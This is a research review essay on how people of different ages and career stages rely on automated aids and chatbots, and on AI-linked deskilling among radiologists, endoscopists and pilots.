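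The number of weapons therefore affects how often a screener ought to follow the aid. To measure how well people tell dangerous bags from harmless ones whatever that number is, psychologists use *sensitivity*. They convert the hit rate and the false-alarm rate into distances along a normal curve, written *z*, and subtract one from the other. For the luggage aid,

sensitivity = *z*(0.90) − *z*(0.25) ≈ 1.28 − (−0.67) = 1.95.

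Someone who flags the same share of both kinds of bag, as a guesser would, scores zero for sensitivity. An aid that caught 80% of the weapons and flagged 13% of the harmless bags would have about the same sensitivity as this one. It would need stronger evidence before it raised an alarm, so it would miss more weapons but raise fewer false alarms.

### Suitcases

McCarley and colleagues had 45 younger and 45 older adults screen luggage, some with an automated aid and some without. The aid improved sensitivity only among the younger adults, although both age groups thought it equally reliable. Seeing the aid's recommendation before rather than after the image made little difference.

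McCarley and colleagues take this to suggest that older people tend to underuse the aid's advice. If so, the younger adults did follow the machine more, as forecast, but they were right to. Copying the aid's verdict on every bag would have given a sensitivity of 1.95, so the older adults could have improved by deferring completely, unless they were already about that good by themselves. Sensitivity measures how well people did and only indirectly how they used the advice, so the older adults may instead have followed the aid just as often but at the wrong moments. Underuse is also not limited to older adults, since people often get less out of such aids than is statistically possible, according to *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*.

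### Deer in the field

In *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid* (Sanchez, 2006), 60 adults aged 18 to 24 and 60 aged 65 to 75 operated a simulated harvesting vehicle for an hour. They used the arrow keys to keep a drifting square inside a box, while a collision-avoidance system monitored the field for deer. They could see the field only while holding down the space bar, so Sanchez could tell exactly when they checked it. Holding the space bar also disabled the arrow keys, so they had to stop steering to look. They lost an acre each time they hit a deer or swerved unnecessarily.

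Sanchez told everyone that the system was very reliable but not perfect. It made 11 errors in 240 fifteen-second periods, so it was right about 95% of the time. Half of each age group had a system that mostly gave false alarms, and the other half had one that mostly missed deer:

| System | Alarms that were false | Silent periods that hid a deer |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly false alarms | 10 of 60 | 1 of 180 |
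| Mostly misses | 1 of 51 | 10 of 189 |

It made sense to check the alarms if the system gave false ones, but more sense to check during the silences if it missed deer. Younger and older adults both learned this, though the older adults took longer.

The older adults checked more of the alarms than the younger adults, but the groups did not clearly differ in how often they checked during silences. The kind of error the system made mattered much more than age. For checking during alarms, Sanchez's measure of effect size was 0.33 for error type and 0.09 for age.

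Although the older adults checked more, overall they avoided fewer of the deer than the younger adults did and took more needless evasive action. They also reported more trust in the system and thought it more reliable, despite their extra checks. Sanchez suggests that they valued the aid more because they found doing two things at once harder. He attributes their extra checks to the time they needed to learn which errors to expect, and doubts that they had any general aversion to technology.

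The older adults' trust did respond to failure. When all the errors came in the second half of the hour, just before Sanchez asked about trust, they were no more trusting than the younger adults.

### When a highly automated system fails

Some engineers worry more about what happens when a machine fails after people have handed most of a task over to it. More automation should help people more when it works and hurt them more when it fails, because they have stopped paying attention. Psychologists call this the *lumberjack effect*, since a taller tree falls harder. Older adults tend to have less working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, so they might be expected to struggle more when they suddenly have to take over.

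Textor (2020), in *The Effects of Increasing Degree of Unreliable Automation on Older Adults’ Performance*, tested this with 43 students, who were about 19 years old on average, and 40 adults with an average age of about 72. They had to send the nearest taxi to a customer, with an aid that was right 80% of the time. One version of the aid only listed all the distances, another gave the three best pairings, and the most automated version gave a single recommendation. This last version is the closest to a chatbot, which usually gives one answer. With three taxis and three customers on the map, the percentages of correct decisions were:

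| What the aid showed | When the aid was right | When the aid was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All distances, in no order | 69 | 73 |
| The three best pairings | 78 | 75 |
| One recommendation | 88 | 64 |

Participants performed best when given a single correct recommendation and worst when given a single incorrect one. The effect disappeared with six taxis and six customers, perhaps because the task had become too hard for everyone.

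Textor compared students born around 2001, who had grown up with smartphones, with older adults born around 1947. The two groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy or in how much a wrong recommendation hurt their performance. However, the older adults took about 9 seconds over each decision, while the students took between 5 and 6. The older adults also had a longer time limit, and in more than half of the conditions they did worse at a second task, answering radio calls. They may have matched the students' accuracy by giving the taxis more time and attention.

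Textor planned the study to detect a large effect, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between the age groups. Because everyone had some form of aid, the experiment also can't show how well either group would have done without one.

### Why the results conflict

Older adults seemed to underuse the aid in the luggage study. In the deer study they checked the aid more and trusted it more, and in the taxi study the aid misled them about as much as it misled students. *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* summarises other experiments in which older adults trusted and depended on automation too much. The tasks differed in several ways that could explain these mixed results.

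Workload is one factor. An aid is more useful to someone who is struggling to keep up, and doing several tasks at once gets harder with age. Textor describes an experiment in which McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2011) had people search a display under time pressure while an alerting system helped them with another task. Heavier workload hurt performance at both ages, and in this experiment the younger and older adults did differ in how well they performed. A busy person may also follow an alarm because they have no time to check it.

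An unreliable aid adds to people's workload because they have to keep checking it. In an earlier experiment, Sanchez and two colleagues tested an aid that was 60%, 80% or 100% reliable. Older adults trusted the 60% aid less than the 80% one, while younger adults rated the two about the same. The older adults also did worse on a second task when they used the 60% aid. So older people seem to trust a good aid more than younger people do and a bad one less, which is roughly what we would want from either group.

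Trust also depends on the type of error an aid makes and how much trouble that error causes. In one experiment Sanchez describes, participants had to take an extra step to verify each false alarm, and false alarms lowered older adults' opinion of the aid more than misses did. In another, with a traffic information system that was right 77% of the time, misses damaged older adults' trust more than false alarms did.

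Textor's results give little support to the usual explanation for over-trust among older people, which is poorer memory. Someone who can't easily recall a machine's earlier mistakes will find it hard to adjust their trust to its record. Textor's older participants scored 23 out of 75 on a test of working memory, compared with 34 for the students, but wrong recommendations did not clearly hurt them more than the students. Among the older adults, those with better memories did no better at the taxi task.

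People of the same generation can use automation differently depending on their experience with the job. Sanchez also tested 20 young men from Iowa and Illinois who had driven tractors and combine harvesters. They checked the alarms more than other young adults did, though they reported no less trust in the system and avoided no more deer. Sanchez suspects that farmers treat any error as a sign that the machine is permanently broken.

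Experimenters also differ in what they count as following an aid. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, participants agreed with an aid in 87% of all trials and in 71% of the trials in which it was wrong. Overall agreement is the cruder measure, and comparing age groups on it could give a different result from comparing them only on trials in which the aid was wrong.

### Do older people trust machines more?

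A *meta-analysis*, which pools the results of many studies, could help settle whether trust in automation rises or falls with age. *A Meta-Analysis Of Factors Influencing The Development Of Trust In Automation* combines 164 comparisons from 30 studies and 63 correlations from another set of 16. But these results cover many possible influences on trust, so they provide limited evidence about any one of them, such as age.

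There is better evidence on trust in general. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Age-Related Differences in Trust* (Bailey and Leon, 2019) pooled 38 data sets and found older adults somewhat more trusting than younger ones, by 0.22 standard deviations. If trust follows a normal curve, a randomly chosen older adult would be more trusting than a randomly chosen younger one about 56% of the time. The gap was wider, at 0.33, when there were signs that the other party was untrustworthy. This is evidence against the idea that older people are more sceptical, although trust in a person may work differently from trust in an alarm.

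Studies of particular technologies more often find greater trust among older adults than younger adults, but the results are mixed. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* lists five studies in which older adults trusted a technology more, including studies of self-driving cars and a customer service chatbot. It also lists two studies, on voice assistants and chatbots that store personal data, in which younger adults trusted the technology more. In *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust*, older pedestrians gave the signals of automated vehicles an average trust rating of 5.2, compared with 4.3 from younger pedestrians. Trust fell after the signals malfunctioned, and the size of the drop did not differ significantly between the age groups.

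Opinion polls often show the reverse, with older people warier of AI and self-driving cars. Part of the reason may be that older people use the technology less, which explained some of the difference in the NORC poll. In a laboratory, everyone has to use the machine. *Trust in automation*, a review of 127 studies, distinguishes between the trust people bring to a system, the trust a situation produces and the trust people learn from using the system. Older people may start with less trust and catch up once they have used a system that works.

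### Participants raised without computers

Sanchez's older participants were born between about 1930 and 1941, and most were over 40 before home computers became common. They checked more of the alarms than the younger participants did, but they also trusted the system more and were no more watchful when it was silent. The experiments therefore give little support to the idea that growing up without a technology protects people from over-trusting it later.

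The farmers fit the forecast better. They had worked with real harvesting machines, and they checked the alarms more than the other young people did. The forecast depends on two assumptions, that people who can do a task themselves are less likely to become complacent and that chatbots will leave fewer people able to do it. A comparison involving 20 farmers is slim evidence for the first assumption and doesn't test the second.

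The younger adults in Sanchez's experiment were born in the 1980s and are now about 40. In the forecast, they belong to the cautious older generation that learned to think before chatbots existed, but at 20 they accepted alarms more readily than the 70-year-olds did. If they now check as often as the 70-year-olds did then, their earlier readiness probably came from youth or inexperience, and today's 20-year-olds may outgrow it too. Repeating the test would be inexpensive because Sanchez's simulator ran on an ordinary computer.

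## Experiments on following a chatbot's advice

People who ask a chatbot for help with a reasoning problem usually adopt its answer, even when it is wrong. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) showed this in three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

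Most participants could consult ChatGPT as often as they liked while they worked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 worked without it:

| | Followed the chatbot after consulting it (%) | Correct answers overall (%) |
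|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | – | 45.8 |
| Chatbot gave the correct answer | 92.7 | 71.0 |
| Chatbot gave a wrong answer | 79.8 | 31.5 |

The 80% adoption rate overstates the harm, because the chatbot's wrong answer was a mistake that people often make by themselves. When the chatbot was wrong, people who had it scored 14.3 points lower than people without it, and they consulted it on 52.8% of those questions. Suppose it made no difference when they didn't consult it. Then each consultation changed their chance of answering correctly by

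- −14.3 ÷ 0.528 ≈ −27 points when the chatbot was wrong
- +25.2 ÷ 0.544 ≈ +46 points when the chatbot was right

So only about a third of the wrong answers that people adopted (27 of every 80) replaced a right one. On these figures, consulting the chatbot would improve people's accuracy on average as long as it was right more than about 37% of the time, since 27 ÷ (27 + 46) ≈ 0.37. Today's chatbots are right far more often than that on such questions. More worryingly, people with the chatbot were more confident in their answers (77% on average, compared with 65% for those without it), although it was wrong about half the time.

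People can resist wrong answers when they have a reason to. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents for each correct answer, plus entry in a lottery, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for everyone else. In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave tried a 30-second time limit, which made little difference to how often people followed wrong answers. Across all three experiments, people followed 73% of the chatbot's wrong answers.

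People who said they trusted AI more also consulted the chatbot more and followed its wrong answers more often. In the first experiment, participants whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), a summary for managers, warns of the danger if an organisation's keenest AI users are the ones who challenge its answers least. The link supports the forecast's assumption that trust leads to unchecked errors. But participants rated their trust after the task, so some may have rated it highly because they had just relied on AI.

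Shaw and Nave do not compare age groups in the main paper, and they list age among the traits for later studies to examine. Their experiments therefore show how readily adults follow a chatbot, but not whether young adults do so more readily than older adults.

### An assistant that is always wrong

Many people never find out whether a chatbot's answer was right. If the woman with the cold takes the decongestant and her blood pressure rises, she may feel nothing and conclude that the advice was good. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much feedback about whether an answer was right matters.

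Participants answered 30 questions, half of them about physics, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned to it, and could change their own answers afterwards. For some participants the assistant was right about all of the first four questions, and for others it was wrong about all four. On the fifth question it always disagreed with the participant. This table shows the percentage of participants who switched to its answer on the fifth question:

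| Fifth question | Learned the correct answer each time? | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95 | 61 |
| One the participant was unsure about | No | 90 | 89 |
| One the participant was sure about, and right | Yes | 67 | 21 |
| One the participant was sure about, and right | No | 38 | 48 |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference. The figures for questions that people were unsure about overstate the assistant's influence, because someone who is half guessing may switch anyway. Jones and colleagues estimated in the first experiment that about 40% would do so by chance. When people were sure of their answer, the chance rate was only about 3%, so it is more striking that 48% gave up a correct answer to an assistant that had always been wrong.

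People's opinions of the assistant poorly predicted whether they followed its advice. Participants who had seen the assistant fail four times rated how likely they would be to follow its advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them had just followed it on a question they were unsure about. Jones and colleagues did not pay participants for correct answers, so they may have tried less hard than they would with a real decision.

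People were better at resisting a false claim when they felt sure of the answer, which gives the forecast some support. When participants in the third experiment got no feedback and disagreed with the assistant on one of the first four questions, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But people who had argued with a bad assistant trusted it no less on the fifth question, even though they had caught some of its errors.

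These participants were American undergraduates, averaging about 21 years old, who had done most or all of their schooling before ChatGPT appeared. According to the forecast, they should therefore be good at noticing an AI's mistakes, but they often missed them, at least over five short conversations. People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade, but those who enjoy effortful thinking were.

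A fourth experiment used a broader sample of US adults, whose average age was 37, and compared AI with human advisers. Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. Overall, they ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with a human adviser 65% of the time. They already agreed with the AI more often in the first conversation, before either kind of adviser had a track record. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and falls when people see it fail.

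This fits two patterns from earlier research. *Algorithm appreciation* is a tendency to prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's, and *algorithm aversion* is a tendency to avoid an algorithm, often after seeing it make a mistake. A person can show both, trusting a system too much at first and losing that trust when it fails. If people of every age begin with high trust, young people may simply have had more time to see chatbots fail. Jones and colleagues do not test this in their main analyses, which do not compare participants by age. Comparing the students with the older adults in the fourth experiment wouldn't test it reliably, because the AI model and the way the researchers chose questions also changed.

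### Two moral dilemmas in Japan

Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, directly compared 56 students aged 19 to 28 with 74 adults aged 65 to 83. Participants considered two well-known moral dilemmas. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Participants rated the sacrifice from 1 (definitely inappropriate) to 6 (definitely appropriate), with no neutral option.

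An experimenter then reminded each participant of their answer and played a video of ChatGPT producing an argument for the opposite view. Participants read the argument aloud and rated the dilemma again. Tamura and colleagues counted anyone who moved to the other half of the scale as having reversed their judgement:

| | Reversed, aged 19–28 | Reversed, aged 65–83 | Gap, with margin of error (points) |
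|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 23% (13 of 56) | 39% (29 of 74) | 16 ± 16 |
| Footbridge | 32% (18 of 56) | 41% (30 of 74) | 8 ± 17 |

The older adults reversed their judgments more often in both dilemmas, but this is weak evidence of a real difference. An analysis of the two dilemmas together gave a *p*-value of .08, meaning that if age made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Researchers usually want a figure below 5%. The older adults' ratings did move significantly further in the switch dilemma, though not in the footbridge dilemma.

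The older adults also changed their minds despite being more confident in their first answers. In the switch dilemma, confidence made people less likely to reverse, which may be why the age gap there widened when Tamura and colleagues adjusted for confidence and several other factors. After that adjustment, older adults' odds of reversing were 4.6 times those of younger adults, though this estimate is very rough, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 15.5. The same analysis found no clear age difference in the footbridge dilemma.

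The two age groups reported about the same trust in AI, and participants who trusted it more were no more likely to change their answer. This seems to conflict with Shaw and Nave's results, but their participants had to decide whether to consult the chatbot, and trust could influence that decision. They could also accept a numerical answer without following the reasoning, whereas the Japanese participants had to read a whole argument aloud and could judge it on its merits.

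### Age or inexperience?

In Tamura and colleagues' sample, age is almost impossible to separate from experience with chatbots, because 84% of the younger adults had used a system like ChatGPT, compared with 12% of the older adults. The older participants may have reversed because the technology was new to them and seemed authoritative. If so, the gap should shrink as older people get used to chatbots.

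Tamura and colleagues had predicted that experienced users would be more receptive, partly because a 2021 study of US local officials by Horowitz and Kahn had linked experience with AI to greater approval of it. Experience did not predict reversal in either dilemma. However, only nine of the younger adults had never used such a system, and only nine of the older adults had used one. Separating age from experience therefore depends largely on these 18 people, who are too few to rule out a sizeable effect of experience.

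Ageing itself is another possible explanation. Tamura and colleagues suggest that older adults may use the chatbot's argument to save mental effort. In the footbridge dilemma, older adults who reversed had lower scores on nearly all parts of an intelligence test than those who did not. There was no such link in the switch dilemma, so the test scores support this explanation only in the dilemma with the smaller age gap.

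The older participants may also have found the arguments more persuasive for reasons that have little to do with AI. Most people initially thought it appropriate to divert the trolley, so they read an argument against sacrificing anyone. Earlier research found that older adults give more weight to such moral rules than younger adults do, so some older participants may have been persuaded by a principle they already held.

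Someone who changes their mind because they find an argument convincing has used their own judgement rather than deferred. Neither dilemma has an agreed correct answer, so a change of mind can't be counted as a mistake. Tamura and colleagues also had no group that read the same arguments from a person, so the older adults might have yielded just as often to a philosophy lecturer or the experimenter.

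*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) found the opposite age pattern in stated trust. Among its 205 participants, those aged 18 to 24 distinguished least between right and wrong AI explanations.

### How far people move toward advice

Psychologists who study advice from people have a more sensitive measure than whether someone switches sides. A participant estimates a quantity, sees some advice and then gives a final estimate. The *weight of advice* is how far the person moved, as a share of the distance to the advice:

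weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 100 coins, sees advice that it holds 160, and settles on 130. The weight of advice is (130 − 100) ÷ (160 − 100) = 0.5. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, and someone who adopts it completely scores 1.

*Cognitive and Emotional Factors Influencing the Incorporation of Advice Into Decision Making* (Leon, Weidemann and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 156 Australians aged 19 to 88 received advice while estimating the number of coins in 12 jars. Scores for how closely they followed the advice averaged 0.63 for young adults, 0.67 for middle-aged adults and 0.62 for older adults, and age had no significant effect. The advice was always within 5% of the right number, so nearly everyone would have done better to follow it more closely, but participants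 didn't know how accurate it was.

The older adults followed the advice as much as the young adults did, but they rated its accuracy lower, at 2.8 out of 5 compared with 3.6.

An earlier experiment did find an age difference. In *The weight of advice in older age* (2021), Bailey, Ebner and colleagues gave 57 adults aged 18 to 37 and 56 adults aged 62 to 84 advice from an expert and from a novice. The older adults gave more weight to advice overall, especially the novice's. In a later paper, three of the same researchers described the difference as limited to the novice's advice. In both accounts, the older adults distinguished less between the expert and the novice, which is consistent with Bailey and Leon's finding that the age gap in trust widens when there are signs that someone is untrustworthy.

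The two experiments may conflict because Leon and colleagues gave no source for the advice in the coin study, so participants could not respond to an adviser's label. If older people are more generous to advisers with weak credentials, that age difference would appear only when participants know who is advising them. Chatbot users know the source of the advice but have few clues about its competence on a particular question, so it is hard to say which experiment their situation resembles more.

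*Older adults' decision-making following bad advice* (Leon, Weidemann and Bailey, 2024) tested how 59 young adults and 54 older adults responded to plainly bad advice in a card game where two of the four decks lost money in the long run. Some participants were told to always choose from one of the losing decks. They followed this advice at first, but by the time they had drawn 60 of their 100 cards, they were choosing the losing decks no more often than participants who had received no advice.

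The older adults made slightly more bad choices overall, but the bad advice did not affect them more than it did the younger ones. These players could see that they were losing, unlike the people estimating coins, and they gave up on the bad source. People in the experiments by Jones and colleagues also did so when they could see the results.

### How much age matters

None of these studies found that younger adults acted on advice more than older adults did. Where behaviour differed, the older group moved further toward the advice. This is only modest evidence against the forecast's claim that younger people defer more, because just one of the studies that compared behaviour by age used a chatbot. The experiments with alarms also gave mixed results.

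Feedback seems to matter more than age, though the tasks studied are too different for an exact comparison. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, the share of participants who followed a consistently wrong assistant fell when they learned the correct answers, by 28 points on questions they were unsure about and 27 points on questions they were sure about. The age gap in Tamura and colleagues' experiment was 8 points in one dilemma and 16 in the other. A 20-year-old who regularly finds out whether a chatbot was right may therefore become warier of it than a 70-year-old who never does.

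The studies are too small to rule out a moderate age difference in either direction. If 40% of one group and 30% of another would follow a piece of advice, researchers would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Tamura and colleagues had groups of 56 and 74 people.

The participants in Tamura and colleagues' experiment were also unusual. All the younger adults were university students, and nobody was between 29 and 64. The older adults scored about 116 on an intelligence test where the average for their age is 100. In the footbridge dilemma, lower-scoring older adults reversed more often, so a typical group of 70-year-olds might be easier to persuade than this one.

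Like the young adults in the polls, these students did not grow up with chatbots. If today's children defer more as young adults than these students did, the comparison with old people could give a different result. But children conformed to robots when adults did not, which suggests that people may be easiest to sway early and late in life, whatever technology they grew up with.

Tamura and colleagues recommend that future studies include middle-aged adults or match the age groups on experience with chatbots. Experienced older users are no longer hard to find, since nearly a quarter of Americans aged 65 and over use a chatbot. If inexperience explains the result in Japan, these users should keep their first answers about as often as equally experienced students do. If they reverse their answers more often, ageing or an upbringing without chatbots becomes the likelier explanation.

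## Professionals who check AI at work

Doctors, pilots, engineers and managers do much of the checking on which other people depend. A patient will rarely find out that a hospital's software missed a tumour, but the radiologist who reads the same scan may notice. If junior professionals catch fewer of a machine's errors than senior ones, there are at least three possible explanations:

- They have little experience, so they are less able to tell when the machine is wrong.
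- They have a low rank, so they feel less free to overrule it.
- They trained with AI from the start and never learned to do the job without it.

People gain experience and rank as they get older. Only training with AI from the start would produce a cohort effect, which the forecast depends on.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious they look. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. In fact the researchers had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to give the system credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, gives the percentage of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

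| Radiologist's experience | AI's suggestion correct | AI's suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

The very experienced radiologists got more than twice as many of the misleading cases right as the inexperienced ones, but still got most of them wrong.

How much a reader's experience matters depends on how often the AI errs. If 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong, inexperienced readers would average about 62% correct and very experienced readers about 71%. If only 5% were wrong and people responded to the errors in the same way, the figures would be about 77% and 80%. A hospital might not notice a gap that small, but a patient whose scan the AI got wrong would still have good reason to prefer an experienced reader.

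Everyone in this experiment saw a suggestion for every mammogram, so the results can't show how many of the misleading cases the radiologists would have misread without one. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) includes a comparison without AI. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. On half of the scans, the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Without AI, inexperienced and very experienced readers both rated these scans as unremarkable 63% of the time. With the false mark, the rate fell to 23% for inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. For readers with moderate experience, it fell from 60% to 47%.

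The inexperienced readers could therefore recognise a harmless scan about as well as the other readers, until the AI contradicted them. They seem to have lacked the confidence to stick to their view. But there were only three readers at each level of experience, so one unusually suggestible person could account for much of the drop.

Doctors can also judge a scan correctly and still act on the AI's mistake. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), residents (doctors in specialist training) categorised breast images and recommended what to do next while seeing a language model's risk estimate. When the estimate was wrong but the residents categorised the image correctly, they changed their recommendation to follow the AI in 19.4% of cases. Low rank could explain this, since a trainee may not want to be the person who ignored a warning.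 The explanation could again be inexperience, since trainees may know less about treatment than about reading images.

Few of the radiologists Dratsch and colleagues tested could have trained with AI from the start, because such tools were still fairly new in 2023. The differences between them are therefore probably due to experience or rank. If so, today's juniors should catch more errors as they become senior, provided they still get the kind of practice that made their seniors good.

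### Managers and their staff

In US offices, managers and executives are more likely than other staff to trust AI over their own judgement. In August 2026, Charter, a workplace research and media company, surveyed 5,002 US office workers who used AI at work. Peck (2026) reports in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* that 34.8% of managers and 32.8% of executives said they trusted AI more than their own judgement, compared with 16.3% of other staff. The sample included 503 executives, so their figure has a margin of error of about 4 points. The difference between executives and managers is within that margin, but both groups clearly differ from other staff.

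Brian Elliott, who co-led the survey, says in *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) that it found "sharper divides by career stage than by age". Executives are usually older than their staff, and hardly any can have grown up with chatbots. If learning to think without AI protected people from deferring to it, we would expect executives to trust it least.

Low rank may even make people more careful. According to Elliott, executives were 3.3 times as likely as workers to use AI outputs that they doubted. He says this was "almost certainly" because they were less afraid of losing their jobs over a mistake. His interpretation suggests that low rank can either discourage or encourage people to question AI. A junior employee might be afraid to overrule a machine that the employer has approved, or afraid to pass on a machine's mistake as their own work. The residents may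 have felt the first fear and the office staff the second.

Some of the executives' trust may also be reasonable. Elliott says leaders mostly need summaries and high-level answers, which AI does well, while their staff deal with specifics, where its weaknesses are more noticeable. More executives (81%) than workers (71%) also said they always or usually fact-check AI output before using it. However, Peck points out that the survey measured what executives say about trust, not whether they follow AI's advice on important decisions.

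An earlier survey of executives found even more deference, with 44% saying they defer to AI's reasoning over their own insights (Fortune, 2025). SAP, which carried out the survey, sells business software and has an interest in executives trusting it.

Batchelder contrasts Charter's executives with young workers, citing a Gallup survey in which 69% of employed Gen Z respondents trusted work done without AI more than AI-assisted work. But the survey only included people aged 14 to 29, so it doesn't show whether young workers are warier than their older colleagues.

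### Doctors who get used to AI

Long experience may protect people less if AI has been doing part of the work. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies, in which a camera searches the bowel for growths. They compared procedures that the doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics began to use it routinely. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* That is a drop of 6 percentage points, or about a fifth. (This is the study of tumour detection that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites.)

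The study was observational, so other changes could have contributed to the drop. The patients before and after were different people, and the doctors may have been busier in the later period or used AI for the patients they were most worried about. A comparison with similar doctors who never received the AI would have helped rule out these explanations.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. For *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. They worked without AI, then with a system that draws a box around possible polyps on the screen, then without it again. The table shows the percentage of procedures in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

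| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7 doctors) | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| Experienced (6 doctors) | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly worse afterwards than before, although the results do not rule out a fall of up to about 5 points in either group. The inexperienced doctors also had more than a year of extra practice between the first phase and the last, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

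Pedersen and colleagues think timing could explain why the two studies differ. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore disappear once a doctor has worked without AI for a while. That would be reassuring about doctors' underlying ability, but less so for a clinic that uses AI every day and suddenly loses it.

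The inexperienced Norwegians averaged 41 years old and the experienced ones 51. Neither group had trained with AI from the start, so the trial compares career stages and can't show a cohort effect.

Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at the records of six Polish doctors, three of whom had used AI during their training. Each doctor had to perform at least 500 supervised colonoscopies to qualify, and the researchers examined the first 1,000 that each performed afterwards without AI. The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. The AI-trained doctors also spent about a minute longer examining the bowel, perhaps because they had learned to look closely from the frequent alerts during training.

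This is the opposite of the forecast, but six doctors are too few to settle the question. Having 6,000 patients makes the estimate for each doctor precise without making the doctors more typical. Before they used AI, the seven inexperienced Norwegians' detection rates ranged from 22% to 46%. If the Polish doctors varied as much, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that two groups of three differed by at least 5 percentage points, even if their training made no difference. Finding growths without AI is also a different skill from noticing when an AI has missed one.

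### Pilots after the autopilot

Airline pilots have already gone through the change the forecast describes. Crews who mostly supervise automation have replaced crews who learned their trade by flying manually. The US Federal Aviation Administration notes in *Flightpath Management* (2022) that pilots, on average, fly by hand for only a small part of a flight, usually takeoff and landing. It lists the loss of manual skill as a potential weakness that appears in accident and incident data.

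The skills that fade fastest may be the ones pilots need to notice a problem. Casner (2014), in *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit*, found that pilots retained their instrument scanning and aircraft control skills reasonably well. Werfelman (2015) reports that 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different levels of automation, and that they did worse at mental work such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner concluded that how well pilots retain these mental skills may depend on how actively they supervise the automation.

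Pilots may not realise that they have lost skill. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. They believed they were still highly skilled, but their flying on all five fell below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate.

The most useful question for the forecast is whether pilots keep what they learned early in their careers. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience or time since flight school did. If early training gave each generation of pilots a lasting level of skill, we would expect time since flight school to matter more. The test is imperfect because pilots who trained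 long ago may have learned more manual flying but have also had longer to forget it.

However, Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, cites research in which pilots who had done a lot of hand-flying in small aircraft often had stronger manual skills when they moved to automated cockpits. Early training probably helps, but pilots still need to practise. At a 2025 conference, the simulation specialist Sunjoo Advani described a senior instructor who struggled to fly straight and level with the automation off (Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*).

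Regulators responded by telling airlines to make pilots practise. US rules require airline training to include manually flown departures and arrivals, recovery from stalls, and flight without reliable airspeed readings. The FAA circular, which is advice rather than law, also recommends that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights, at times for the whole flight. It suggests testing pilots with unexpected situations, because they know the standard exercises so well that these may not reveal their true skill.

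The European regulator is more hesitant. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) encourages manual practice but recommends that airlines carefully assess when pilots should do it on commercial flights, since automation has made flying safer overall. Its recommendations are not mandatory, and European airlines' policies range from using full automation except at takeoff and landing to switching it off whenever possible.

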